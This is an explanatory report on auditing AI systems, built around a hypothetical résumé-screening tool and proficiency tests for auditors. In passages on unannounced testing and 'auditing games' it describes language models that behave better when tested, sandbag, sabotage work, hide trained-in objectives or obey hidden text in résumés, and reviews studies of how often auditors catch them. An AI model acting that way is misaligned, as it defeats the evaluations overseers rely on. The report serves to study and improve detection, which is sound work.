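The most useful precaution is to test without warning. With the employer's agreement, the auditor submits test applications through the public careers page over several weeks, mixed in with real ones, without telling the supplier the dates or names. The contract should allow this, and someone has to withdraw the applications before recruiters spend time on them. The auditor also runs the same résumés in an announced session. If the tool invents a qualification in 1 of 400 announced summaries and 12 of 400 unannounced ones, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and because the résumés were the same, something else must differ between the two settings. The supplier may have swapped the system, the model may have reacted to the test, or somebody may have left a setting wrong. Even before finding the cause, the auditor knows that the announced result does not reflect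 ordinary use.

An average that weights tests and real use equally can hide a difference between them. *The Evaluation Differential* gives the example of a model that behaves well in every test and badly in all real use, which has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both. The paper recommends that auditors report the two conditions separately and limit their claims accordingly. A failure in a test still shows that the system can fail, but a low failure rate supports a claim about real use only if the test setting did not suppress the failure. In a numerical example invented for the paper, a model deceives in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If testing suppresses deception by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

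Live logs avoid the problem of staging because the auditor samples what the tool did with real applicants before anyone knew which cases would matter. The supplier should send a copy of each record to the auditor or another outsider as the tool produces it. This exposes later changes to the log, though the supplier could still falsify a record before sending it. The auditor should also check that the log is complete, for example by comparing it with the mail server's list of rejection emails. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that every important record should state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it excluded. They cite a monitoring service that had to set aside 82 web addresses because its readings might be partial. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped exactly at the service's size limit. A signature on such a record would show that it was genuine,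 but not that it was complete.

To check that the audit system and the live one run the same version, the auditor can have the supplier compute a digital fingerprint of the software on each, and should watch while this is done. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any file changes. It will not cover a language model that the supplier rents, because the files belong to another company. For a rented model, the auditor can record the model's identifier from the request logs and send the same 300 résumés to both systems. If the tool normally gives a different recommendation on 2% of repeat runs, the auditor should expect about 6 mismatches. If there are 24, the two systems almost certainly differ. A result near 6 is weaker evidence that they match, because a modest update might leave most recommendations unchanged.

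These checks work only on a system that is already in use. Before release, a developer has no live logs and no ordinary users among whom to hide a test, and some dangerous tasks occur only in tests. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, is a partial substitute. Li and colleagues recommend reporting each test result together with how easily the model recognises that test. If a model shows no deception in 500 runs but can identify nearly all of them as tests, the auditor should report both facts and state that the rate of deception in real use is undetermined.

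## What auditors need to know and what their certificates test

Checking the résumé tool requires several skills. Someone has to trace rejection emails back to a review log, decide how many pairs of résumés are enough, hide text in a file in ways the supplier did not expect, and recognise a nursing qualification that a résumé gives only as initials. Few people can do all of this well, so an employer hiring an auditor needs to know which parts a candidate can do. A certificate may be the only evidence available, and its value depends on what the holder had to do to earn it.

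### The skills the work requires

An auditor needs to know how to get from a claim to evidence that another person could check. This involves routine habits, such as recording where each file came from, keeping a copy nobody can edit, and writing down the criterion before looking at the results. Someone who has audited company accounts already has most of these habits. Accountants look for unrecorded sales by starting from the delivery notes rather than the sales ledger, and an AI auditor can similarly start from the mail server's rejections rather than the review log.

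Statistics helps in reading a supplier's figures as well as in planning tests. Suppose the supplier reports that the tool forwarded 35% of women and 26% of men, and offers this as proof that it does not disadvantage women. The applicants fall into two job families:

| Job family | Men forwarded | Women forwarded |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 160 of 800 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Care | 100 of 200 (50%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
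| Total | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |

Women did worse in both job families. They come out ahead in the total only because most of them applied for care jobs, where the tool forwards a larger share of applicants of either sex. An auditor with no statistical training could check the supplier's arithmetic, find no mistake and pass the claim.

Knowing machine learning and the software around a model helps an auditor see where a test can go wrong. For example, an auditor might submit the same résumé five times and get five identical summaries. The model may have produced only the first, because many systems save their answers and return the saved one when an identical file arrives, to avoid paying to run the model twice. The four copies would then not be evidence that the model is consistent. An engineer would think to ask about this, or would change a trivial detail in each file.

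Security testing takes a different temperament, because the tester for claim (c), about hidden instructions, has to think like an applicant who wants to cheat. If the tool strips out white text on a white page, the tester tries tiny letters, text behind a photograph, or the description field attached to an image. This depends more on knowing how document files work than how language models work. The tester should also know how to protect the findings, since applicants could use a trick that beats the tool.

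A lawyer helps decide what to measure. Discrimination law in many countries distinguishes between treating two people differently because of their sex and applying one rule to everybody that puts one sex at a disadvantage. A claim that a system "treats men and women alike" could refer to either kind of discrimination. Matched pairs of résumés test for the first kind, and comparing selection rates tests for the second, so an auditor who doesn't know the distinction may test for the wrong one. The lawyer also advises on whether the auditor may copy real applicants' files or send in fictitious applications.

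Many close calls depend on knowledge of the field. Suppose the tool describes an applicant as a registered nurse, but the résumé never uses those words and instead lists an "NMC PIN". A reader from outside health care marks the description as an invention. A recruiter of British nurses accepts it, knowing that the Nursing and Midwifery Council issues that number to nurses on its register. The recruiter would also notice a real invention that an outsider might miss, such as a summary that turns "assisted with ventilated patients" into "trained in ventilation".

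None of this helps much if the auditor believes whatever the supplier says. Suppose the supplier blames a dozen bad summaries on a server problem on the afternoon of 3 May. That could well be true, but a sceptical auditor asks for the server's error log and checks whether the other summaries from that afternoon were also bad. The Hugging Face investigators found the gaps in their records by this kind of checking. Auditors should doubt their own results as well. If the women's copies in a paired test do worse, the auditor should check that both sets of copies were saved in the same format.

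### A team for the résumé tool

| Member | Main work | What would go unchecked without them |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | Fixes the criteria, traces cases, interviews recruiters | Claim (d): rejections that never entered the review log |
| Statistician | Sets sample sizes, calculates ranges, separates job families | Claim (a): a bias that a small or pooled test hides |
| Machine-learning engineer | Runs the installed version, checks for saved answers, calibrates any AI grader | Claim (b): whether the error rate belongs to the tool or to the test |
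| Security tester | Searches for hidden text that changes a recommendation | Claim (c): any trick missing from a ready-made list |
| Employment lawyer | Chooses the comparison that matters in law, clears the use of applicants' data | Claim (a): unequal outcomes among real applicants |
| Recruiter from the same field | Judges summaries against résumés, repeats a sample of reviews | Claim (b): what counts as an invention; claim (d): whether the rejections were sound |

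The employer doesn't have to pay for six full-time people. The lawyer may be needed for only a day or two, and one person can often cover statistics and machine learning. Some combinations are risky, though. Whoever builds a test should not be the only one to decide which odd results to throw out.

The recruiter is probably the member an employer is most tempted to choose from its own staff. That is reasonable for claim (b), which concerns the supplier's work, but a bad idea for claim (d), because the employer's recruiters would be judging their own reviews.

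### What people in the trade think

The best evidence on how practitioners see these skills is *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI. It is based on 15 semi-structured interviews, held between November 2024 and February 2025, with people working in AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification.

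The interviewees broadly agreed on three areas of competence: technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management. They thought no one person was likely to have deep expertise in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to generalists with a little of each. One defended including social scientists on such teams, saying, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." Another pointed out that the skills needed depend heavily on which claims an auditor is trying to verify and from what evidence.

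But the interviewees differed so much on what AI assurance involves in practice that Groves and colleagues could find no coherent set of activities behind the term. Some with a finance background wanted to reserve "audit" for its regulatory meaning, while others used it as a convenient label with clients.

Groves and colleagues add a skill missing from the table above, the ability to explain one's work to colleagues from another discipline. The lawyer on the résumé team might say that a selection gap matters if it is "substantial", but the statistician needs a number. If neither can explain their terms to the other, the team may test against a threshold that the lawyer would have rejected. Groves and colleagues also warn that companies may struggle to afford so many specialists. British firms told the UK government much the same, and said that smaller firms in particular struggle to attract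 and keep suitable people.

The government also commissioned research on auditors' skills with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The research found that every audit role needs knowledge of risks, regulation and the sector concerned. Roles that examine governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those that assess systems need deeper technical knowledge. Firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.

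Fifteen interviews cannot show how common a view is, and several interviewees had a commercial interest in the answers. The people Groves and colleagues thank by name include the heads of two organisations that certify AI auditors. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is partial and that the interviewees' incentives may conflict. The preference for teams is still fairly convincing, because a seller of certificates would seem to have more reason to exaggerate the value of training than to play down what a single certified person can do.

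### Whether training makes a difference

The people interviewed for that study did not have to show that trained auditors find more faults. The largest relevant dataset comes from factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether suppliers to international brands complied with the brands' codes on matters such as child labour, working hours, wages and fire safety. They reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

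The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the factory, such as its industry. They also adjusted for the size of the audit team, the year, and how many times the factory had been audited before. They measured a team's training by the number of in-house courses its most trained member had completed. These courses taught practical skills, such as interpreting national labour law and spotting manipulated payrolls.

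Each extra course taken by a team's most trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, or about 2%. A team whose most trained member had taken nine courses would report about one more violation than one whose most trained member had taken two. The effect is modest against an average of 6.5 violations, but one more violation can matter if it is something as serious as a locked fire exit.

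More experienced teams also reported more violations, but the effect shrank as experience grew. Short and colleagues measured a team's experience by the longest time any member had worked at the auditing company. On their published coefficients, a team whose longest-serving member had five years there would report roughly a fifth more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. Going from five years to nine would add only a few per cent. They suggest that experienced auditors get better at finding problems but also use more discretion about which ones to cite.

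Audit teams that included someone with a graduate degree did not report significantly more violations, although 87% of teams had nobody with a master's degree, which makes an effect harder to detect. The researchers also found no evidence that the number of violations reported varied with how many team members had trained in the rules of a particular certification scheme, such as the SA8000 standard for working conditions. Courses in how to audit, however, were associated with more reported violations. An employer choosing between AI auditors might reasonably give more weight to practical training than to familiarity with a standard, though the study did not look at examinations and its auditors were not testing software.

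Several features of the teams and the contract had effects of similar size. Teams reported about 4% fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before. All-female teams reported about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more. When the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand, teams reported 0.6 fewer violations, about as many as four extra training courses would add.

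The study was observational, so the better-trained teams might have gone to factories at times when there was more to find. The company told the researchers that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes this less likely. The researchers also replaced each team's training and experience with averages for the local office that staffed the audit, and the results were statistically indistinguishable.

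The measure is a bigger weakness. Short and colleagues counted the violations that auditors reported, but nobody knew how many there actually were. A trained team that reports seven violations may have found one that others would have missed, or it may have written up something trivial that others would have let pass. Distinguishing these cases would require testing auditors on faults that the organiser already knows about.

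### What the certificates require

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, requires candidates for its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certificate to already hold one of 16 qualifications, according to its *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*. Fourteen are accountancy titles from various countries, and the other two are the Certified Internal Auditor title and ISACA's own Certified Information Systems Auditor. Holders of ISACA's title qualify automatically, while holders of the other 15 must also work mainly in IT audit or IT advice.

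The AAIA certificate has no compulsory course. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts 150 minutes, according to *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*, a course description from the training company Digicomp. Candidates take it on a computer at a test centre or, in most countries, at home under remote supervision. Those who pass pay a $50 processing fee, agree to a code of ethics and, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, complete ten hours of further training in AI each year.

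ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* divides the content into three parts: AI governance and risk (33%), AI operations (46%), and auditing tools and techniques (21%). Techniques for testing AI systems are one of seven topics under operations, and audit testing and sampling is one of five under tools. If the topics within each part carried equal weight, about 10 of the 90 questions would deal with testing or sampling. ISACA also lists 23 further skills. Nearly all begin with "evaluate", and none requires the candidate to run a system. A good multiple-choice question can test whether someone knows why 20 pairs of résumés are too few, but not whether they would notice five suspiciously identical summaries.

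The entry conditions allow an accountant who works in IT audit to take the exam without ever having run a language model, but exclude an engineer who has spent five years testing language models unless she also holds one of the 16 qualifications. An ISACA brochure mentions "some technical experience with AI systems" among the standards for holders, but ISACA's steps for applicants do not include it. The entry conditions make sense if the certificate is meant to teach experienced auditors about AI, which is how ISACA presents it. The employer in the example could treat an AAIA holder as a plausible lead auditor, but would learn little from the certificate about who should test claims (a) to (c).

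BABL AI, which also carries out audits, and ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors under their own curricula, according to Groves and colleagues. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and codes of conduct. The International Association of Privacy Professionals has a certificate in AI governance that grew out of its courses for privacy officers, and Groves and colleagues class it as a scheme for people who work inside companies. Those people may need to know how to set up a review process, whereas an outside auditor needs to know how to check whether the company follows it.

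In September 2025 the UK government found it difficult to judge the quality of the certificates available, and noted that no organisation issuing them had accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation body. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to know which. An employer can learn something about a certificate by asking its holder what they needed before they could enrol, how long the training took, how the examiner assessed them, and whether they had to test a working system. It is probably more useful to ask for a report the holder wrote, with the client's name removed, and have the statistician read it.

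ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, not for individual auditors. Accreditation bodies can use it to judge certifiers, and UKAS was piloting accreditation for this kind of certification in 2025. If the supplier of the résumé tool holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the employer has good reason to ask whether the certifier is accredited. Accreditation shows that the certifier can audit management systems, but the employer would need separate evidence that it can measure how often a tool invents qualifications.

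### Examinations on a working system

Some certificates for penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, require candidates to attack practice machines under time pressure and then write a report on what they did. An examiner can see whether the candidate got in and whether someone else could repeat the attack from the report.

A similar exam for AI auditors would give each candidate a working résumé tool, a claim to check and a day to do it. The examiner would assess whether the candidate asked what the claim meant, chose a large enough sample, noticed that the tool saved its answers, and reported an uncertainty range with the rate. The exam could reveal a poor sampling plan, but a day is too short to show whether a candidate can win a nervous recruiter's trust.

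Such exams are expensive to run, and examiners have to keep building new practice systems because candidates may learn the existing ones instead of the skill. Auditing a claim also has a less clear outcome than breaking into a machine. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a rounded-up length of experience counts as an invention, and the marking scheme would have to allow for that. Even so, the exams seem worthwhile, because buyers will take the certificate as proof that the holder can test.

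### Setting a minimum now or waiting

Nearly all the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted some form of certification or accreditation. They disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation. They also disagreed about whether an imperfect standard is better than none.

Those who favour setting standards early argue that even a flawed one gives the trade momentum and a shared direction. Several interviewees criticised New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools because it requires a ratio of selection rates but no test of the tool's accuracy, though some still thought it had helped make audits normal. One interviewee proposed compulsory annual audits from 2027, arguing that a deadline would give the trade a couple of years to prepare. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, has called for a register of AI assurance professionals. Buyers already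 rely on audits, and without a minimum standard for auditors, nothing stops an unqualified person from selling them one.

The case for waiting to certify auditors is that people have not yet agreed what they should be tested on. The UK government concluded that it "may be premature" to set up a regulated professional body and standard immediately. Under its 2025 roadmap, a consortium that includes existing professional bodies would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that auditors need from the companies they check. Certification or registration of individuals would follow, possibly starting with auditors, whose work the government considers relatively mature. The roadmap sets no date for this step.

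The government also considered certifying audit methods and accrediting audit firms, and decided that the market was not ready for either. It worried that a certified method might imply a consensus that does not exist, and would be hard to update as practice improved. In cybersecurity, certifying a product under an international scheme called the Common Criteria takes six months to a year on average, which is slow compared with how quickly AI changes.

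Certificates for individuals can go out of date too. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. The same interviewee said it was hard to find something general enough to last in a fast-moving field but precise enough to mean anything. Some interviewees feared that a weak standard would turn audits into symbolic compliance and discredit the profession.

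The two sides disagree mainly about whether a bad minimum requirement is easier to fix than having none. It may not be. For example, a rule requiring every AI auditor to hold an accountancy or IT audit qualification would exclude many of the people best able to test claims (a) to (c), and those already qualified would have little reason to support changing it. One interviewee made a related complaint that the audit requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act are so demanding that the work has gone largely to the four biggest accounting firms.

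The uncertainty affects some skills less than others. The number of tests without a failure needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% is the same for a language model as for a batch of light bulbs, and will be the same for whatever replaces language models. An examiner could already use a working system to test whether someone can handle evidence, plan a sample and report a range, without waiting for agreement about how to evaluate agents. Groves and colleagues recommend certificates made up of separate modules for different specialisms, and the UK government points to the Cyber Security Council, which sets a common standard of competence for its profession alongside specialisms. A short compulsory exam on the lasting skills, with optional modules that expire after a few years, would fit either model. The certificate should state plainly that it does not certify the holder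 to audit AI agents.

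## Testing auditors on planted faults

When an audit finds nothing, either the system is sound or the auditor missed a fault, and the report looks the same either way. Short and colleagues' count of factory violations left the same doubt. A second team can recheck a sample, as researchers arranged for pollution audits in Gujarat, India, but it may overlook the same things as the first. Someone who plants faults knows beforehand what they are and can count how many each auditor missed.

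*Automating ML for Science* (2026) illustrates why agreement between auditors is not enough. The researchers had AI agents do machine-learning research and used other AI models to check whether the agents had cheated. Models from three companies each audited the same 40 runs, and all 120 verdicts were "no cheating". Either no run involved cheating or the three models shared a blind spot. The researchers therefore gave the auditors five earlier runs that they knew contained cheating, and concluded that all three reliably caught the obvious kinds. But five runs is a small sample, and an auditor that catches only 55% of cheats would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

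### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 résumé tools on the market have a serious fault, and that an auditor never reports a fault in a sound tool. An auditor with a detection rate of 30% finds 60 of the faulty tools and passes the other 140 along with the 800 sound ones. About 15% of the clean reports (140 of 940) belong to faulty tools. Without an audit, an employer who knew the overall fault rate would put the chance of a fault at 20%, so the employer learns very little from a clean report. An auditor with a 90% detection rate passes only 20 faulty tools, and the chance of a fault after a clean report falls to 2.4%.

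The share of faulty tools matters too. If half of all tools were faulty, a clean report from the better auditor would still leave a 9% chance of a fault.

An auditor's detection rate has to be measured with a test, because it can't be worked out from past reports or a multiple-choice certificate. Small tests give imprecise estimates. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in models, a rate of 70% with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. Suppose an auditor of résumé tools had the same record, and 20% of the tools had a fault. The chance that a tool with a clean report was faulty would be about 14% if the auditor's true detection rate were 35%, and 1.7% if it were 93%.

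An auditor has to find all 29 of 29 planted faults to show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is above 90%. An auditor whose true rate was exactly 90% would manage that slightly less than 5% of the time. If the test allows one miss, it needs 46 faults. Good auditors will often fail these tests. An auditor who finds 95% of faults has a 23% chance of finding all 29, and a 32% chance of finding at least 45 of 46.

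### Laboratories and weld inspectors

Like an auditor who finds no faults, a laboratory that reports no lead in a town's water may be right, or its instrument may be badly calibrated. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends samples with a known amount of lead to many laboratories, which measure them without being told the amount. Organisers commonly score each result by subtracting the correct value and dividing by the spread expected among competent laboratories. If the correct value is 10 micrograms per litre and the spread is 1, a laboratory that reports 13.5 scores 3.5. Organisers usually treat a score above 2 as a warning and one above 3 as a failure.

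ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17043 Conformity assessment*, a summary by an American accreditation body, describes proficiency testing as an essential tool for demonstrating competence and notes that a poor result can signal an emerging problem. The standard itself applies to the organisers of the tests and, according to its co-publisher IEC (2023), covers their competence, impartiality and consistency in running schemes. Impartiality would matter for AI audits, since an organiser that also sold audits would have a reason to set questions its own staff could answer. ILAC's *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023*, a notice from the international association of accreditation bodies, gave organisers until 31 May 2026 to move to the current edition.

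Laboratories often know which samples come from the test and may take extra care with them. Some organisers therefore disguise test samples as ordinary orders.

Inspectors who use ultrasound to look for cracks in reactor welds also qualify on prepared specimens. The organiser mixes welded pieces that have cracks of known size and position with sound pieces. An inspector passes by finding enough of the cracks without reporting too many in sound metal. The qualification normally covers the procedure and equipment as well as the person, because an inspector who finds cracks with one instrument has not shown that she can find them with another. A qualification for AI auditors could likewise name the testing software and the number of days the auditor had.

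### Auditing games

AI researchers call their version an auditing game. One team trains a fault into a model, and another team, which does not know what the fault is, looks for it. In Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the fault was a hidden aim of getting high scores from the software that graded the model during training. Three of the four teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The fourth team was the only one limited to a customer's access (Goyal and colleagues), which may explain why it failed, but with four teams and one model the difference could also be due to skill.

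Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic replaced them with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. A single agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and tended to settle on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the results may not carry over to an unfamiliar fault.

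Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, ranging from flattering the user to quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was also trained not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts per model. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which sends the model many varied prompts at once. On the hardest group of models, its average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

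Detection rates varied widely between faults, which these averages don't show. With ordinary chat, the agent spotted an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but it rarely noticed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed this behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version. The same agent would have scored higher on a benchmark with more flattery and less favouritism. The 896 attempts behind each average cover only 14 behaviours, so they contain less information than their number suggests.

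### Why a test needs sound systems

An auditor who declares every system faulty has a detection rate of 100%. AuditBench cannot identify such an auditor, because all of its models are faulty and it does not penalise wrong guesses. In a commercial audit, a supplier that received ten suspected faults, only one of them real, would have to investigate the other nine.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on sound models as well as faulty ones. The faulty models sandbagged, meaning that they did worse on a test than they could. In the experiment, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, a team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to examine five models, two of them faulty. The team classified only one model correctly. It flagged all three sound models and one faulty one, and judged the other faulty one fit for release. After another 80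 person-hours, with permission to train the models itself, it caught the faulty model it had missed and cleared one sound model, but withdrew its correct verdict on the other faulty one. Its final score was two out of five, the same as if it had flagged every model.

The researchers gave some of the models without planted faults harmless oddities to see whether the auditors would overreact. They also note that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

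*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result, also with five models. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and two were sound. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor, given two hours to judge the models from the agent's results, classified all five correctly. The agent's summaries and scores pointed to only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence disappeared when it averaged over thousands of them.

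This was close to a best case. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, and the auditor, Samuel Bowman, is a co-author who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits. Taylor's team faced models designed to defeat it. Neither result gives a detection rate for AI auditors in general, because the rate depends on the auditor, the fault, the method and the time allowed.

False alarms reduce the value of both possible verdicts. In the following table, 20% of systems are faulty before the audit.

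| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 2.4% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.7% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% | 4.8% | 31% |
| 30% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the auditor flags faulty and sound systems equally often, so an employer could ignore the report and lose nothing. The second row is more worrying in practice, because an auditor with those rates sounds excellent, yet nearly a third of the suppliers she reports would have done nothing wrong. Suppliers would soon learn to dismiss her findings.

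Extra tools can also cause false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make the models more honest by altering their internal signals. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent pursued these, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a fault by giving a finished model extra training on examples of it, which can leave traces that a natural fault would not. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method matters. They used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up. They adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often under every method, then looked for it with four tools that examine a model's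 internals.

Success varied widely with how the habit was planted. Mixing it into the model's original training data, the method closest to natural training, often produced the hardest cases. The researchers also passed the habits on to clean models by training them on the replies of faulty ones. One tool's success rate was 41.1% on the models trained directly and 16.3% on these copies. The tools generally worked best when they could compare the faulty model with an earlier, clean version, which a real auditor may not have.

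Planted faults may also be too hard to find. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that training a model directly to fool auditors may make a fault harder to find than one that arises by accident.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran the experiment closest to the résumé tool in *How to train your model organism*. They trained a medical question-answering model to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then examined 163 versions. It identified the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily, and did better on versions that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. The auditor started with ten of the model's answers that showed the bias, which gave it a considerable advantage over an auditor who does not know whether there is anything to find.

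Wang and colleagues propose checks on whether a faulty model is realistic. The model should show the fault when, and only when, the trigger is present, keep its general abilities, and write much as it did before. These checks do not show whether a test is too easy or too hard. Among the versions with a gender bias, those that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less about the bias, while among those with a racial bias, the ones with better medical knowledge revealed more.

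*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether results from such games carry over to natural behaviours. That caution seems right for faults that come from a model's training. An auditor who misses an unconcealed planted fault will probably miss a similar natural one, but finding planted faults is weaker evidence that an auditor will find natural ones.

The problem is smaller for the résumé tool because many of its possible faults come from settings and ordinary software. A text extractor that skips the second column of a résumé has the same effect whether or not someone planted the error. An organiser can also reinstall a version of a real tool from before the supplier repaired it.

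### A proficiency test for auditors of the résumé tool

Suppose an organiser that sells no audits prepares four packages a year. Each contains a working résumé tool, fictitious applications, policies, logs, emails, and people who play the recruiters and the supplier's staff in interviews. Each package makes the four claims (a) to (d) and two more: (e) the supplier tested the installed version for bias before release, and (f) the tool has had no serious incident in the past year. That gives 24 statements, of which the organiser makes 10 false. The false ones might include:

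| Planted fault | Claim | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The tool forwards fewer women, but only for part-time posts | (a) | Paired résumés run against part-time advertisements |
| Summaries add a driving licence when the advertisement asks for one | (b) | Summaries of the same résumé for different jobs |
| The tool obeys text in a file's "author" field | (c) | Résumés with altered file properties |
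| Rejections sent on Sundays bypass the recruiters | (d) | Mail server records compared with the review log |
| The bias report is dated a week before the supplier built the version it describes | (e) | The report and the software's build record |
| For two weeks in March the tool ranked every applicant from one agency last; the supplier has since repaired it | (f) | Customer complaints, which the incident register omits |

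The last three are visible only in the records, so the organiser should publish separate scores for faults in behaviour and faults in documents. If six of the ten faults are in behaviour and a firm finds only those, its 60% overall detection rate would hide that it missed every fault in the documents.

For each statement, the auditor answers "holds", "fails" or "cannot tell" and gives evidence that someone else could check. Taylor and colleagues had a referee mark how clear the evidence was, and a similar rule would stop a firm from earning points with a vague remark about possible bias. "Cannot tell" should count as a miss when the statement is false, because otherwise a firm could avoid every error by never reaching a verdict. A few of the true statements should look suspicious. For instance, duplicate emails could make a complete review log seem to have gaps.

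The organiser has to check the sound tools for faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults their models already had, and Bowman found a misleading report by one of the two sound models in his test. The language model inside the résumé tool might already favour one sex in some jobs, and an auditor who reported this would be right. The organiser could run 10,000 matched pairs for each job family before the test, and should give auditors credit for finding any real fault it did not plant.

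A firm that found all ten faults in one year would have shown a detection rate above about 74%. After three years without a miss, it would have found 30, one more than it needs to support a claim of 90%. If it had also raised no false alarms on the 42 true statements, its false alarm rate would be below about 7%. These figures treat the statements as independent, which favours the firm, because one with a weak statistician will tend to miss several faults of the same kind. The organiser would learn faster than any single firm. If 17 of 20 firms auditing the same packages miss the Sunday rejections, buyers know to ask every auditor about that fault.

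Firms would tell one another the answers, so the organiser needs new faults every year. TrojAI, an American government research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, had an easier task. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a public leaderboard for software that tries to detect faulty models. According to *Cassandra* (2020), a paper on one such detector, early rounds used 200 and then 1,000 small models that recognise traffic signs, half of them faulty. Competitors submitted their software for testing on a separate set of models that NIST kept back. With 500 faulty models, the margin of error for a detection rate is at most about 4.5 percentage points either way. An organiser could test the automated parts of an AI audit in the same way, but not interviews with recruiters.

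Firms that know they are being tested will send their best people. To see the work customers normally get, the organiser could ask firms to agree in advance that one of next year's ordinary commissions may contain planted faults, and then have a cooperating employer commission the audit. This would cost the price of an audit.

An employer can try something similar on its own by planting one fault in the evidence, such as a rejection that appears in the emails but not in the review log. Suppose the employer thinks its auditor is equally likely to detect 90% or 30% of such faults. If the auditor misses the planted fault, the chance that the lower figure is right rises to about 88%, whereas finding it raises the chance that the higher figure is right to only 75%. The audit contract should permit the exercise, and the employer has to disclose the planted record before the auditor signs the report.

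## How often audits in other sectors find failures

Unlike the organiser of a proficiency test, people who study real audits almost never know how many faults there are to find, because a failure is counted only when somebody discovers it.

Deterrence makes the number of failures found even harder to interpret. Suppose 100 companies in one country falsify their accounts, and auditors catch 30 of them. In another country, fear of equally capable auditors keeps all but 10 companies honest, and the auditors catch 3. Auditors in both countries catch 30% of the companies that falsify their accounts. The second country's auditors report a tenth as many failures, although their audits may have prevented 90.

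Most comparisons of audit regimes do not measure how often audits find failures. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine regimes in high-risk industries to advise governments on who should audit advanced AI. They state that they did not measure the regimes' effectiveness directly, but examined conditions thought to underlie it, such as auditors' independence and competence. Other studies come closer by examining who exposed known failures, using an event that revealed hidden ones, or having someone other than the auditor measure the outcome.

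### Who finds fraud first

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, surveys its members every two years about frauds that people committed against their own employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips first exposed 43% of them, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. External audit first exposed about 2%, although 83% of the victims had an outside firm auditing their accounts.

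Auditors reply that finding fraud is not the main purpose of a financial audit. They give an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material errors, meaning errors big enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on them. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at about 5% of profit before tax, or $1 million for a company that earns $20 million. The median loss in ACFE's cases was $104,000. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, and 6% involved false financial statements. The frauds that external auditors found were larger, with a median loss of more than $300,000.

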